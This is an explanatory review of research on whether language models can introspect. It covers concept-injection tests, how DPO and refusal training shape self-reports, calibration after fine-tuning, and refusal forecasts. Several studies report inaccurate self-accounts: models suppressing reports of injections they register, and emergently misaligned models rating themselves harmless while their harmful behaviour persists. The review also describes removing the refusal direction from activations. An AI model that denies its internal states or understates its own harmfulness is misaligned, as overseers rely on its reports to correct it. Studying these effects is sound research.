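If the assistant still reported 40 injections but named 2 concepts instead of 15, the training might only have given it a new default guess, as "apple" was for Qwen. The gaslight test couldn't reveal any loss in a model that could never tell an injection from a strange prompt, because its score would already be at chance.

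The detection rate can also stay the same when the ability to detect injections gets worse. If the assistant still reported 40 of 100 injections after the training, but now also reported one in 38 of 100 trials without an injection, its detection rate would be unchanged, but it could barely distinguish trials with an injection from those without.

The publisher would also have to decide whether to recalculate the concept vectors after training and search again for the best layer and strength. If it kept the old settings, the score could fall just because the assistant now responded best to injections at a different layer. A new search would avoid that, but the scores before and after training would then come from different injections.

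## How introspection changes across training stages

The Allen Institute releases checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each stage of its OLMo models' training. Several groups have tested these checkpoints for introspection, and they disagree about when the ability appears. Some found that it appears during preference optimization, near the end of post-training, and others found that it appears during pretraining. The timing could affect how fragile the ability is, because if a short round of training created it, another short round might undo it.

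### Detecting injected concepts before and after post-training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares the base version of Gemma 3 27B with the finished assistant on the concept injection test. The score is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that reports an injection 40% of the time, whether or not there was one, scores zero.

The base model claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of the trials without one and, at all but the strongest setting, in 39.5% to 41.7% of the trials with one. At those settings, its claims therefore didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. At the researchers' usual layer and strength, the base model scored −2.7 points and the assistant scored 38.2.

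The base model might have failed because of the format, since it had no training in playing an assistant. The researchers gave it the conversation as plain text, with "User:" and "Assistant:" before each turn. When they gave the finished assistant similar text without its usual chat formatting, it detected fewer injections but still produced no false positives. It did produce false positives when they presented the test as a story or as a conversation between characters called Alice and Bob. Format therefore affects the score, but plain text alone doesn't explain the base model's false positives.

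Lindsey found the same in the base models tested at Anthropic. Most had fairly high false positive rates, and none correctly named injected concepts more often than it falsely claimed to detect one.

In OLMo-3.1-32B, the change occurred during DPO, which followed supervised fine-tuning and preceded reinforcement learning. The model scored −11.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO, when its false positive rate was close to zero. It was still weak at introspection, detecting and correctly naming only 3.5% of the injected concepts.

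The score of −11.5 is odd. A model that couldn't register injections at all should score about zero, but this one reported an injection less often when there had been one than when there hadn't. Incoherent replies may account for some of this, because the judge counted them as failures to detect.

### Which part of preference optimization matters

To find out what DPO had contributed, the researchers trained copies of the OLMo model from the supervised stage. They used LoRA, a single pass through 5,000 pairs from OLMo's own preference data, and several variations on the method:

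| Further training | Detection minus false positives (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen reference copy | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with the preferred answer chosen at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
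| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original | −15.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answers | −16.2 |

The researchers conclude that DPO succeeded where supervised fine-tuning didn't mainly because it contrasts answers, making one more likely relative to a worse one. All three methods that succeeded did this. Exposure to good answers can't explain the difference, because standard DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers used the same ones. Keeping the model close to its starting point can't explain it either, because the drift penalty didn't help supervised fine-tuning and DPO worked without its reference copy.

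The direction of the preferences also matters, but it may not account for the whole gain. DPO with random preferences raised the score by 12 points, from −11.5 to about zero. A score of zero means no discrimination, so this isn't evidence of introspection, but it suggests that some of the 26-point improvement from standard DPO came from removing whatever had made the original score negative.

The subject of the pairs mattered less. Training on any one of eight subject areas gave a positive score, from 3.8 points for safety to 14.9 for multilingual data, with 8.3 for code and 7.8 for mathematics. The safety score is only slightly larger than its stated uncertainty of 2.7 points. Leaving out any one subject still gave a score of at least 8.3. Applying DPO directly to the OLMo base model gave a score of 8.4, so supervised fine-tuning wasn't a necessary first step.

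The result depended heavily on the training settings. DPO's β setting controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. In OLMo, the score was 5.8 with a β of 0.01, 14.4 with 0.1, and −0.3 with 0.5. On the Gemma base model, a β of 0.1 failed, with a score of −4.9. The best setting for Gemma gave only 4.6, far below the finished assistant's 38.2, so something else in Google's post-training must have contributed a great deal.

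In these experiments, a small amount of training was enough to produce the ability, at least in a weak form. The law publisher's DPO run would be much larger if it used as many pairs as Thede and colleagues did. But the experiments don't show how easily the ability could be lost. Every OLMo run in the table began with a model that couldn't yet discriminate, so the −13.5 after supervised fine-tuning shows that this training failed to create the ability, but not whether it would destroy it in a model that already had it.

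### Refusal and learned denial

If post-training produces introspective reports, it may also hold them back. To test their hypothesis that learning to refuse teaches models to deny internal states, the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from the activations of the finished Gemma assistant:

| Gemma 3 27B assistant | Ordinary | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Injections detected | 10.8% | 63.8% |
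| Injections detected and correctly named | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positives | 0% | 7.3% |

The ordinary model's detection rate is lower here than in the earlier results because the researchers used injections of half the usual strength. The altered model became less coherent with stronger injections.

Removing a direction doesn't give a model any new examples to learn from, and neither does the subtraction that Palit and colleagues used to recover old facts. The result is therefore good evidence that the assistant already had information about many of the injections it denied. The rise in false positives shows that the altered model was also more likely to answer yes, which alone would increase detection even if its information about injections hadn't improved. That would still be a form of suppression, because the model had the information before the change.

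The effect varies widely between models. The researchers repeated the experiment with a simpler procedure on Gemma and four other assistants with between 8 and 32 billion weights. At the best combination of layer and strength, the gap between the detection and false positive rates grew by 58.2 points in Gemma and 14.6 in OLMo. At the weaker injection strength, the average gain was 32.9 points in Gemma and almost nothing in OLMo. Removing a random direction of the same size didn't help at most settings.

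The researchers also tested the idea by training five finished assistants on preference pairs. In one set of about 1,000 pairs, the preferred answers affirmed having internal states and the rejected ones denied it. In another, the preferred answers claimed only some functional counterpart to human feelings. At the weaker injection strength, training on the first set improved discrimination in four models and training on the second improved it in all five, while false positives stayed near zero. Training on pairs whose preferred answers were worded tentatively had no effect, so the gains seem to depend on whether the training affirms or denies internal states.

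How denial works inside the model is less clear. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, the features described earlier, which promote a default "no", still responded to injections as usual. The direction that best separated easily detected concepts from poorly detected ones was also almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. Refusal and the default "no" therefore seem to be at least partly separate, and the researchers suggest that removing refusal may let the model use evidence it normally ignores.

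Lindsey tested "helpful-only" variants of Claude, which share a pretrained model with the public versions but were post-trained differently to minimise refusals. Some older public models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only variants did better. In the injection test, however, some of these variants often claimed injections that hadn't happened. When the Opus 4 variant did this, it most often named "apple" and "elephant". Three variants, of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, reported injections significantly more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Helpful-only post-training also put less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of refusals.

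### A single trained vector

Another experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* improved detection without changing any of Gemma's existing weights. The researchers trained one bias vector, a list of numbers that they added to the activations at a single layer on every trial. They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts, and each example included the correct answer about whether a concept had been injected. On 100 other concepts, the best vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points. The model still produced no false positives.

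The researchers interpret this as evidence that the assistant already had the ability but seldom used it. Testing on new concepts does not rule out that training taught the ability, because the model has to detect whether there was an injection regardless of the concept. Practice on 400 concepts could teach it to do so for the rest.

Two other facts support the researchers' view. A single vector can store very little, so it probably couldn't create a new detection mechanism. The model also did best at much the same injection layers after training as before, which suggests that the vector amplified an existing process. Training a similar vector for the base model would be a useful check. If detection rose just as much there, the vector would reveal little about what post-training had suppressed.

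### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for suppressed reports in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding assistant. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The model could answer correctly only by using its stored activations from the first exchange.

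When the researchers asked directly about an injected thought, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They added a document to the prompt that explained how information from earlier text reaches later layers and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one. With the same question, documents about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less, as did filler text of the same length.

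Pearson-Vogel and colleagues traced the signal by applying the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the injection was therefore present late in the model's processing, even when its most likely answer was "no".

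The researchers offer three possible reasons for the fall. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities or self-awareness. Pretraining text may rarely show an AI system introspecting successfully, which would make "yes" an unlikely continuation. Or the question may be so unusual that the model defaults to a cautious "no". They tested none of these explanations, but they note that the most direct test of the first would be to compare base and assistant versions of a model.

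Part of the effect may also come from general uncertainty. Injections hardly changed answers to plain factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, the shift was larger for confusing questions than for questions about introspection.

The informative document doesn't help every model. With it, Qwen2.5-72B had an accuracy of 88.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether any concept seemed "particularly salient", without explaining what they had done, its accuracy was still between 68% and 84%. The model might be able to answer that question from the concept's ordinary influence on its processing, without detecting an injection.

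A developer who tested introspection with one fixed prompt before and after fine-tuning could easily misread the result. Adding or removing one document in the prompt shifts Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detection rate between about 40% and near zero, with no change to the weights.

### Locating a disturbance before post-training

The case for pretraining comes from tests in which models have to locate a disturbance. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked which it was. They used two disturbances that carry no meaning. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest, and Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation.

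All eight assistants tested, from six model families, reached accuracies of around 80% or higher, and most reached 100%. At moderate disturbance strengths, the same models could still say, for example, which sentence was about animals even when the other one had been disturbed, so a habit of picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question couldn't explain their accuracy.

The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B did better than chance, and the versions from every later training stage exceeded 95% accuracy. When the researchers counted only "A" and "B" answers, the base model was also almost perfect. They also tested ten checkpoints from the first and longest stage of pretraining. Accuracy stayed near chance for most of that stage and rose only in the last few checkpoints, well after the model had learned to answer simple questions about the sentences. The last of these checkpoints was less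 accurate than the released base model, so accuracy must have risen again in the later stages of pretraining.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a harder version of the sentence localization test that Hahami and colleagues devised. They injected either a concept vector or a random vector into one of nine sentences, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The OLMo 3 32B base model chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time after a strong injection at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time after an injection of the same relative strength at layer 6.

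A base model can therefore locate a disturbance, but its accuracy depends heavily on where the disturbance starts. An injection this early may resemble a change to the words, so the 89.6% result may partly reflect the model's ability to notice strange text, which every base model practices a great deal.

Rubin and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the activations at the point where the model would answer. With injection at the first layer, the probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time after only 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The network's design carries some information about location forward without training, and the model learns to use it in its answers much later.

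This makes success at localization weaker evidence of introspection, because the model may only be reading out an easily accessible signal. It also shows the same gap between the information in the model and the answers it gives that appears in the studies of suppression. With injection at layer 6, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the base model 37.7%. Safety training can't explain that gap, because the base model had no post-training.

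### Reconciling the two accounts

These are the main results for the OLMo models with 32 billion weights:

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an injected concept (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | many false positives | −11.5 points | +9.8 points |
| Report dropout or noise, yes or no (Fornasiere and colleagues) | at chance | "yes" more often as strength rises | same pattern, fewer "yes" answers |
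| Choose the disturbed sentence from two (Fornasiere and colleagues) | above chance | over 95% | over 95% |
| Choose the altered sentence from nine (Rubin and colleagues) | 37.7% or 89.6%, depending on the layer | not tested | not tested |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A model choosing between sentences only has to identify which one was disturbed more. A yes-or-no question also requires a threshold for how much disturbance counts as a "yes", and a bias towards either answer can hide the model's ability to detect the disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation because they gave both tasks to the same base model. It answered the yes-or-no question at chance, with or without a disturbance, but located the disturbed sentence almost perfectly.

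Pretraining can therefore supply information about a disturbance before post-training teaches the model to report it reliably. Rubin and colleagues don't present their results as refuting the DPO finding, because they didn't test yes-or-no detection or any post-trained model.

The different tasks don't fully explain the difference in results. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo could report dropout and noise to some extent but couldn't report injected concepts. The dropout and noise experiment disturbed a single sentence in every layer and accepted a one-letter answer. The concept experiment injected a concept at one layer, kept injecting it throughout the reply, and had a judge grade free text. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and researchers could test this by giving the same checkpoint both kinds of disturbance with both kinds of question.

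The studies also suggest different things about what DPO teaches. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO made OLMo more inclined to say "no" when unsure, without making it less sensitive to disturbances. After DPO, OLMo said "yes" less often when asked about a disturbance, but the drop was even larger for questions it had no way of answering, such as whether a coin the researchers had flipped landed on heads. It still said "yes" when that was clearly correct. The researchers therefore rejected the idea that OLMo had learned to deny disturbances in particular.

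Their conclusion may not hold for weak disturbances. In the two-sentence test, OLMo stayed at chance up to a dropout rate of 6% after supervised fine-tuning and up to 26% after DPO. The threshold for Gaussian noise didn't change. The yes-or-no test based each stage's range of strengths on these thresholds, so it didn't test the DPO model on the weakest dropout.

A general habit of saying "no" is a better explanation for OLMo's results than for Gemma's. Removing the refusal direction helped OLMo little on average, which is consistent with it having no special tendency to deny internal states. Gemma improved far more, so such a tendency may play a larger part in its results.

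DPO must also have changed how an injected concept affected OLMo's answer. That habit alone would make OLMo claim fewer injections on both kinds of trial, which could shrink a negative score towards zero but wouldn't normally make it positive. Gemma shows signs of a similar change. In the finished assistant, an injection makes the strongest feature promoting "no" much less active, but this effect is substantially weaker in the base model. Post-training seems to have developed part of Gemma's detection mechanism as well as making its answers more cautious.

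### Retesting a model that can already introspect

These studies follow introspection as it develops during training. To measure how easily fine-tuning damages it, researchers would need to take a model that already detects injections well, fine-tune it on unrelated or safety data, and test it again. Some existing experiments come close to this design.

OLMo's final stage of training was reinforcement learning, which followed DPO. The model's accuracy at locating a disturbed sentence stayed above 95%, and the model reported disturbances only slightly less often than before. This suggests that the ability to locate disturbances can survive further training. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. OLMo was also never good at reporting injected concepts.

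The preference experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* included a closer match. As a control, the researchers trained the same five finished assistants on about 1,000 generic pairs from OLMo's preference data. They plot the results but don't discuss them. The control would be a mild test of fragility anyway, because this kind of training gave OLMo the ability.

Two other results from those experiments point to possible damage. Training on about 1,000 pairs meant to change only a model's tone sharply increased false positives in its reports. The preferred answers in these pairs expressed surprise, awe or delight, while the rejected ones were flat but competent. Supervised fine-tuning on the data that affirmed internal states often led models to claim injections indiscriminately. Both datasets were related to introspection, though. The second taught models to affirm having internal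 states, so the loss may be a direct result of what they were taught rather than a side effect.

Gemma 3 27B would be a good model for the missing experiment because its detection rate is fairly high and its false positive rate is close to zero. Researchers could train one copy on legal answers, another on legal preference pairs, and a third on refusals, then test all three on injection detection, sentence localization, coding and reasoning. If a copy detected fewer injections, they could remove the refusal direction to see whether detection improved.

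Researchers would need to check for both false negatives and false positives. The training-stage results suggest that the copy trained on refusals might deny more real injections. The copy trained on legal answers might start reporting injections that hadn't happened, as OLMo did after supervised fine-tuning.

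## Confidence and self-prediction after fine-tuning

Nobody has yet run that experiment on a model like Gemma, but researchers have tracked simpler kinds of self-knowledge through fine-tuning. They have asked models how likely an answer is to be right, whether they would refuse a request, how they weigh one consideration against another, and how harmful they are. Researchers can check each of these reports with ordinary tests, without injecting anything.

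### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the legal assistant answers ten questions with 90% confidence in each answer. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions if it gets nine right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if it gets only six right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

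The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The assistant scores 0.09 with nine right answers out of ten and 0.33 with six. With six right, 60% confidence would have made it perfectly calibrated again, but its score would still have been 0.24. A rising Brier score can therefore mean that a model has become less accurate, worse at estimating its accuracy, or both.

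OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. More recent experiments measure calibration and other abilities before and after fine-tuning on particular data.

### When stated confidence gets worse

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained the assistant Qwen3-4B on facts about invented authors, on chemistry, or on instructions in Galician. Before and after training, the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and gave its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

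Standard supervised fine-tuning on the invented authors raised accuracy on that task from 53.5% to 83.5%. On TruthfulQA, it raised the Brier score by 14.7 points (0.147 on the scale above) and lowered accuracy by 13.9 points. If the model had given 90% confidence to every answer before and after fine-tuning, the drop in accuracy alone would have added about 11 points to the Brier score. Most of the increase may therefore have come from the model not lowering its confidence as its accuracy fell.

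The same researchers repeated the training with a learning rate that shrinks when the loss is high, which largely prevented the other declines. The table gives changes in points. The general tests cover common sense, knowledge and instruction following.

| Training data and learning rate | General tests | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score (a rise is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors, standard | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
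| Invented authors, adjusted | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |
| Chemistry, standard | −10.9 | −5.9 | +1.4 |
| Chemistry, adjusted | −1.6 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Galician, standard | −14.3 | −7.8 | +6.2 |
| Galician, adjusted | −2.4 | −4.0 | +3.3 |

The second row comes closest to comparing damage to introspection with damage to other capabilities. General abilities held steady and TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score rose by 9.1 points. If the model had given every answer the same confidence as before, the fall in accuracy could have added at most 2.6 points to the Brier score. The rest must come from changes in the model's confidence or in which questions it got right. In that run, the model's ability to judge its own answers suffered more than its accuracy.

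Standard training on chemistry did the reverse: it lowered the general tests by 10.9 points and left the Brier score almost unchanged. Calibration therefore isn't always the first to degrade, even in a single model. None of these tests involved writing programs. The standard Galician row also needs some caution, because the paper gives identical TruthfulQA and Brier changes for another training method.

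### Overconfidence from familiar material

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, traced overconfidence to training examples that the model could already answer. They sampled Llama 3 8B's answers to questions from a science test, sorted the questions into known and unknown, and built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. The more known questions a set contained, the worse the fine-tuned model's calibration. Even one known question in five harmed calibration somewhat. The pattern also appeared on two tests from outside the training data.

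When the model trained on known questions, its test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. This can happen because the training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. For example, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The model's average confidence ended above 85% on both right and wrong answers. Training on unknown questions raised accuracy and confidence together.

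A general assistant has already learned a good deal of law, so many of the legal publisher's examples would cover known material. Removing those examples doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known examples, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another. They had more success adding a penalty that limits confidence only on examples the model has mastered. In Llama 3 8B, the penalty cut calibration error by an average of 57% compared with standard fine-tuning.

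Their account does not fit well with the results for Qwen3-4B, whose Brier score rose most after training on authors invented to be new to it. But Wang and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, while Prashant and colleagues asked the model for a number. Fine-tuning could improve one measure and damage the other. Recording both in the same model would show whether fine-tuning had changed the internal signal or only the stated number.

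### Predicting its own behaviour

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own responses to prompts, and found that each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the main limitation, which Binder's team also acknowledged. A model could work out its response silently and then report the feature of that response it was asked about. That would take some access to the response, but no knowledge of how the model produced it.

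*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four assistants without training them. Each model read a request and predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, ranged from harmless educational questions to plainly harmful ones.

Accuracy alone would favour a model that happened to guess "refuse" at the right overall rate, so Gondil also used a measure of sensitivity:

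*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that predicted 84% of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for 16% of the requests it answered would have a *d*′ of about 2. A model that predicted refusal at the same rate for requests it refused and requests it answered would have a *d*′ of zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would refuse a request 95.7% of the time, with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 3.25. Llama 3.1 405B had a similar sensitivity, 3.29, but was right only 80% of the time because it expected to refuse far more often than it did. All the models did worse on requests that they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. GPT-5.2 was right about two-thirds of the time on these.

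All four models had been through safety training, so that training can coexist with accurate forecasts of refusal. It isn't clear that the forecasts needed self-knowledge. Most requests produced nearly the same response every time, and anyone who knew that assistants refuse requests for weapons could have predicted many of them. Binder's team had compared models' forecasts with an outsider's, but Gondil didn't. Gondil also had no measurements from before safety training. The publisher could provide them by asking its assistant for forecasts before and after the refusal training. If the assistant's later forecasts still described its old behaviour, the training would have changed its behaviour without updating its self-knowledge.

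### Reporting preferences learned in fine-tuning

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether self-reports keep up when fine-tuning changes what they describe. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. A random weight between −100 and 100 governed how much each attribute counted, and the character chose the option with the higher total:

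total = Σ weight × attribute

If Macbeth gave ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area −40, he would prefer a small condo with high ceilings. The models were given 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated with the learned weights at 0.10 and −0.01. The weights were random, so the fine-tuned models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the conversations included none of the models' own choices from which to infer them.

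Fine-tuning changed the models' self-reports along with their behaviour, but the two matched only loosely, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. The same examples that taught a model to favour high ceilings might separately have taught it that "Macbeth likes high ceilings", and the model could repeat that fact without drawing on whatever drives its choices.

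A second round of fine-tuning, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also made the models more accurate about preferences they had not acquired through this fine-tuning.

### Self-ratings through harmful fine-tuning and back

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked models' self-reports through two rounds of fine-tuning. They relied on emergent misalignment, a known effect in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. They first fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code, then retrained each model on correct answers or secure code.

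At every stage they scored the models' responses to 320 prompts designed to provoke harm, and had the models rate themselves. Some of the self-ratings were direct questions and number scales. In another format, the model showed which trait applied to it by its choice of language when answering an unrelated question. The averages below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Training data | Behaviour, after harmful training | Behaviour, after retraining | Self-rating, after harmful training | Self-rating, after retraining |
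|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models scored 0.07 for behaviour. Across all 15 versions, behaviour and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. The training examples included no requests for a model to describe itself, so the self-ratings changed as a side effect, and in the right direction both times.

The self-ratings were least reliable after the models were retrained on trivia to repair their behaviour. The largest model's behaviour score fell to 0.18. Judging from the averages, the two smaller models' scores fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, but their self-ratings dropped too. A developer who relied on those models' self-ratings would have thought the repair had worked. The comparison is a little unfair, because the behaviour score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt, and a model that is usually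 harmless might reasonably rate itself as harmless.

The paper doesn't claim to have proved introspection. Harmful training may give a model a villainous persona that includes describing itself as a villain. The model could then call itself harmful without examining its own behaviour. The experiment can't distinguish this from introspection because it measured only what the models wrote.

### What confidence training teaches

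Fine-tuning can improve calibration as well as damage it. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B and measured how often the most common answer came up. They converted this frequency into a confidence value, based on how accurate answers with that frequency were, and trained the models to state that value with the answer.

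After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53% to 76%. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model hadn't just become better at mathematics. The gains were smaller on medical, legal and other unfamiliar questions. They also didn't reliably carry over to a closely related task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks together worked better.

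In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, each with LoRA and a linear probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The models' stated confidence before training barely correlated with this probability (0.04), while the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of that gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking the model for a number.

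The researchers compared the predictions with another quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*

*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *M* is the number of options. With four options, a model has a consistency of 0 if it splits its probability evenly, and about 0.88 if it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. If the 97% option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.01.

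Models' predictions of their own accuracy tracked actual accuracy on questions close to the training data, but tracked consistency on more distant ones. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted that it would do well on many questions that it reliably got wrong. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on new arithmetic problems very well, but their predictions tracked consistency on science and medical questions.

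Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. Consistency is like first-person knowledge because it is a property of the model's current state and is available for any question. The other signal is like third-person knowledge because an observer could learn from the model's record which topics it tends to get wrong. This distinction may help explain overconfidence after fine-tuning. If a model bases its confidence on how concentrated its answers are, training that concentrates them will make it more confident, whether or not the answers become more accurate.

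Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used *d*′ to separate this kind of self-knowledge from a habit of answering "yes". They asked models a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. Gemini 3 Flash's two responses agreed 90.7% of the time, mainly because it answered most of the factual questions correctly and nearly always answered "yes" when asked whether it knew the answer, but its *d*′ was only 0.68.

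One training method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each on its answers and its self-reports, and moves the weights towards the better copies. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the sensitivity index *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while factual accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%. A small subset of the weight changes produced most of the improvement in the models tested, which might make the ability easy to overwrite or easy for a developer to protect. Training the improved model on legal examples and repeating the test would show which.

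### How far this bears on injected concepts

Of these abilities, reporting confidence is the most similar to detecting an injected concept, because the consistency of a model's answers is a fact about what is happening inside it at that moment. Qwen3-4B's Brier score rose while its other scores held steady, and this gives a weak reason to suspect that introspective reports are fragile. The reason is weak because a model computes how concentrated its answers are as part of answering, and doesn't need to detect anything unusual about its processing to do so.

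Learned preferences and self-ratings are less closely related to injection detection. They concern lasting tendencies, which training could store as facts about the model or the character it plays. An injected concept is present for only one trial, so no stored description can help the model detect it. Self-ratings more or less survived two rounds of fine-tuning, but that is little evidence about whether injection detection would.

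Accurate forecasts of refusal don't show that introspection survived fine-tuning either. An assistant could predict its refusals almost perfectly and still answer "no" every time it is asked whether it detects an injected thought. Safety training doesn't discourage a model from saying that it refuses requests for weapons, but it may well teach the model to deny having internal states, as the experiments on Gemma's refusal direction suggest.

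If confidence training doesn't reliably transfer even between two ways of asking a model how sure it is, confidence results are a poor substitute for an injection test. However, collecting them alongside an injection test would take little extra work. Asking the three fine-tuned copies of Gemma how confident they are in each coding and reasoning answer would show whether calibration and injection detection decline together.

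## Measuring fragility on a common scale

The size of a drop in score depends on the test as well as on the model. The same amount of damage could therefore lower a model's coding score from 50% to 38% and its reasoning score from 95% to 92%, even though the first drop is four times as large. Introspection is harder still to compare, because a model's answers depend on how readily it reports an injection as well as on how well it can detect one.

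### Starting scores and steepness

Scores have more room to move in the middle of their range than near the top. Statisticians allow for this by converting a score *p* into log-odds:

log-odds = ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Losses in different capabilities can be compared in logits, or log-odds. Suppose a model scores 50% in coding and 95% in reasoning, which are 0 and 2.94 logits. If both fall by 0.5 logits, the scores drop to 38% and 92%. Relative scores like CapTrack's don't correct for the different starting points, so they would show a fall of about 24% in coding, enough for the label "catastrophic", and about 3% in reasoning.

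Tests also differ in steepness, which is how sharply the score responds to a change in ability. A common model of test results represents it by *s*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. If ability then falls by 0.5, the score drops to 38% on a test with a steepness of 1 and to 27% on a test with a steepness of 2. Tests of many-step tasks tend to be steep. A model that gets each step of a ten-step program right 99% of the time completes about 90% of such programs without an error, but at 95% per step it completes about 60%. On a test of one-step questions, the same damage would lower the score only from 99% to 95%.

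Steepness also matters in injection tests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma 3 27B's detection rate followed an S-shaped curve as the researchers moved the injected vector from the average for poorly detected concepts towards the average for easily detected ones. On such a curve, a slightly weaker signal greatly reduces detections near the middle but has little effect near the ends.

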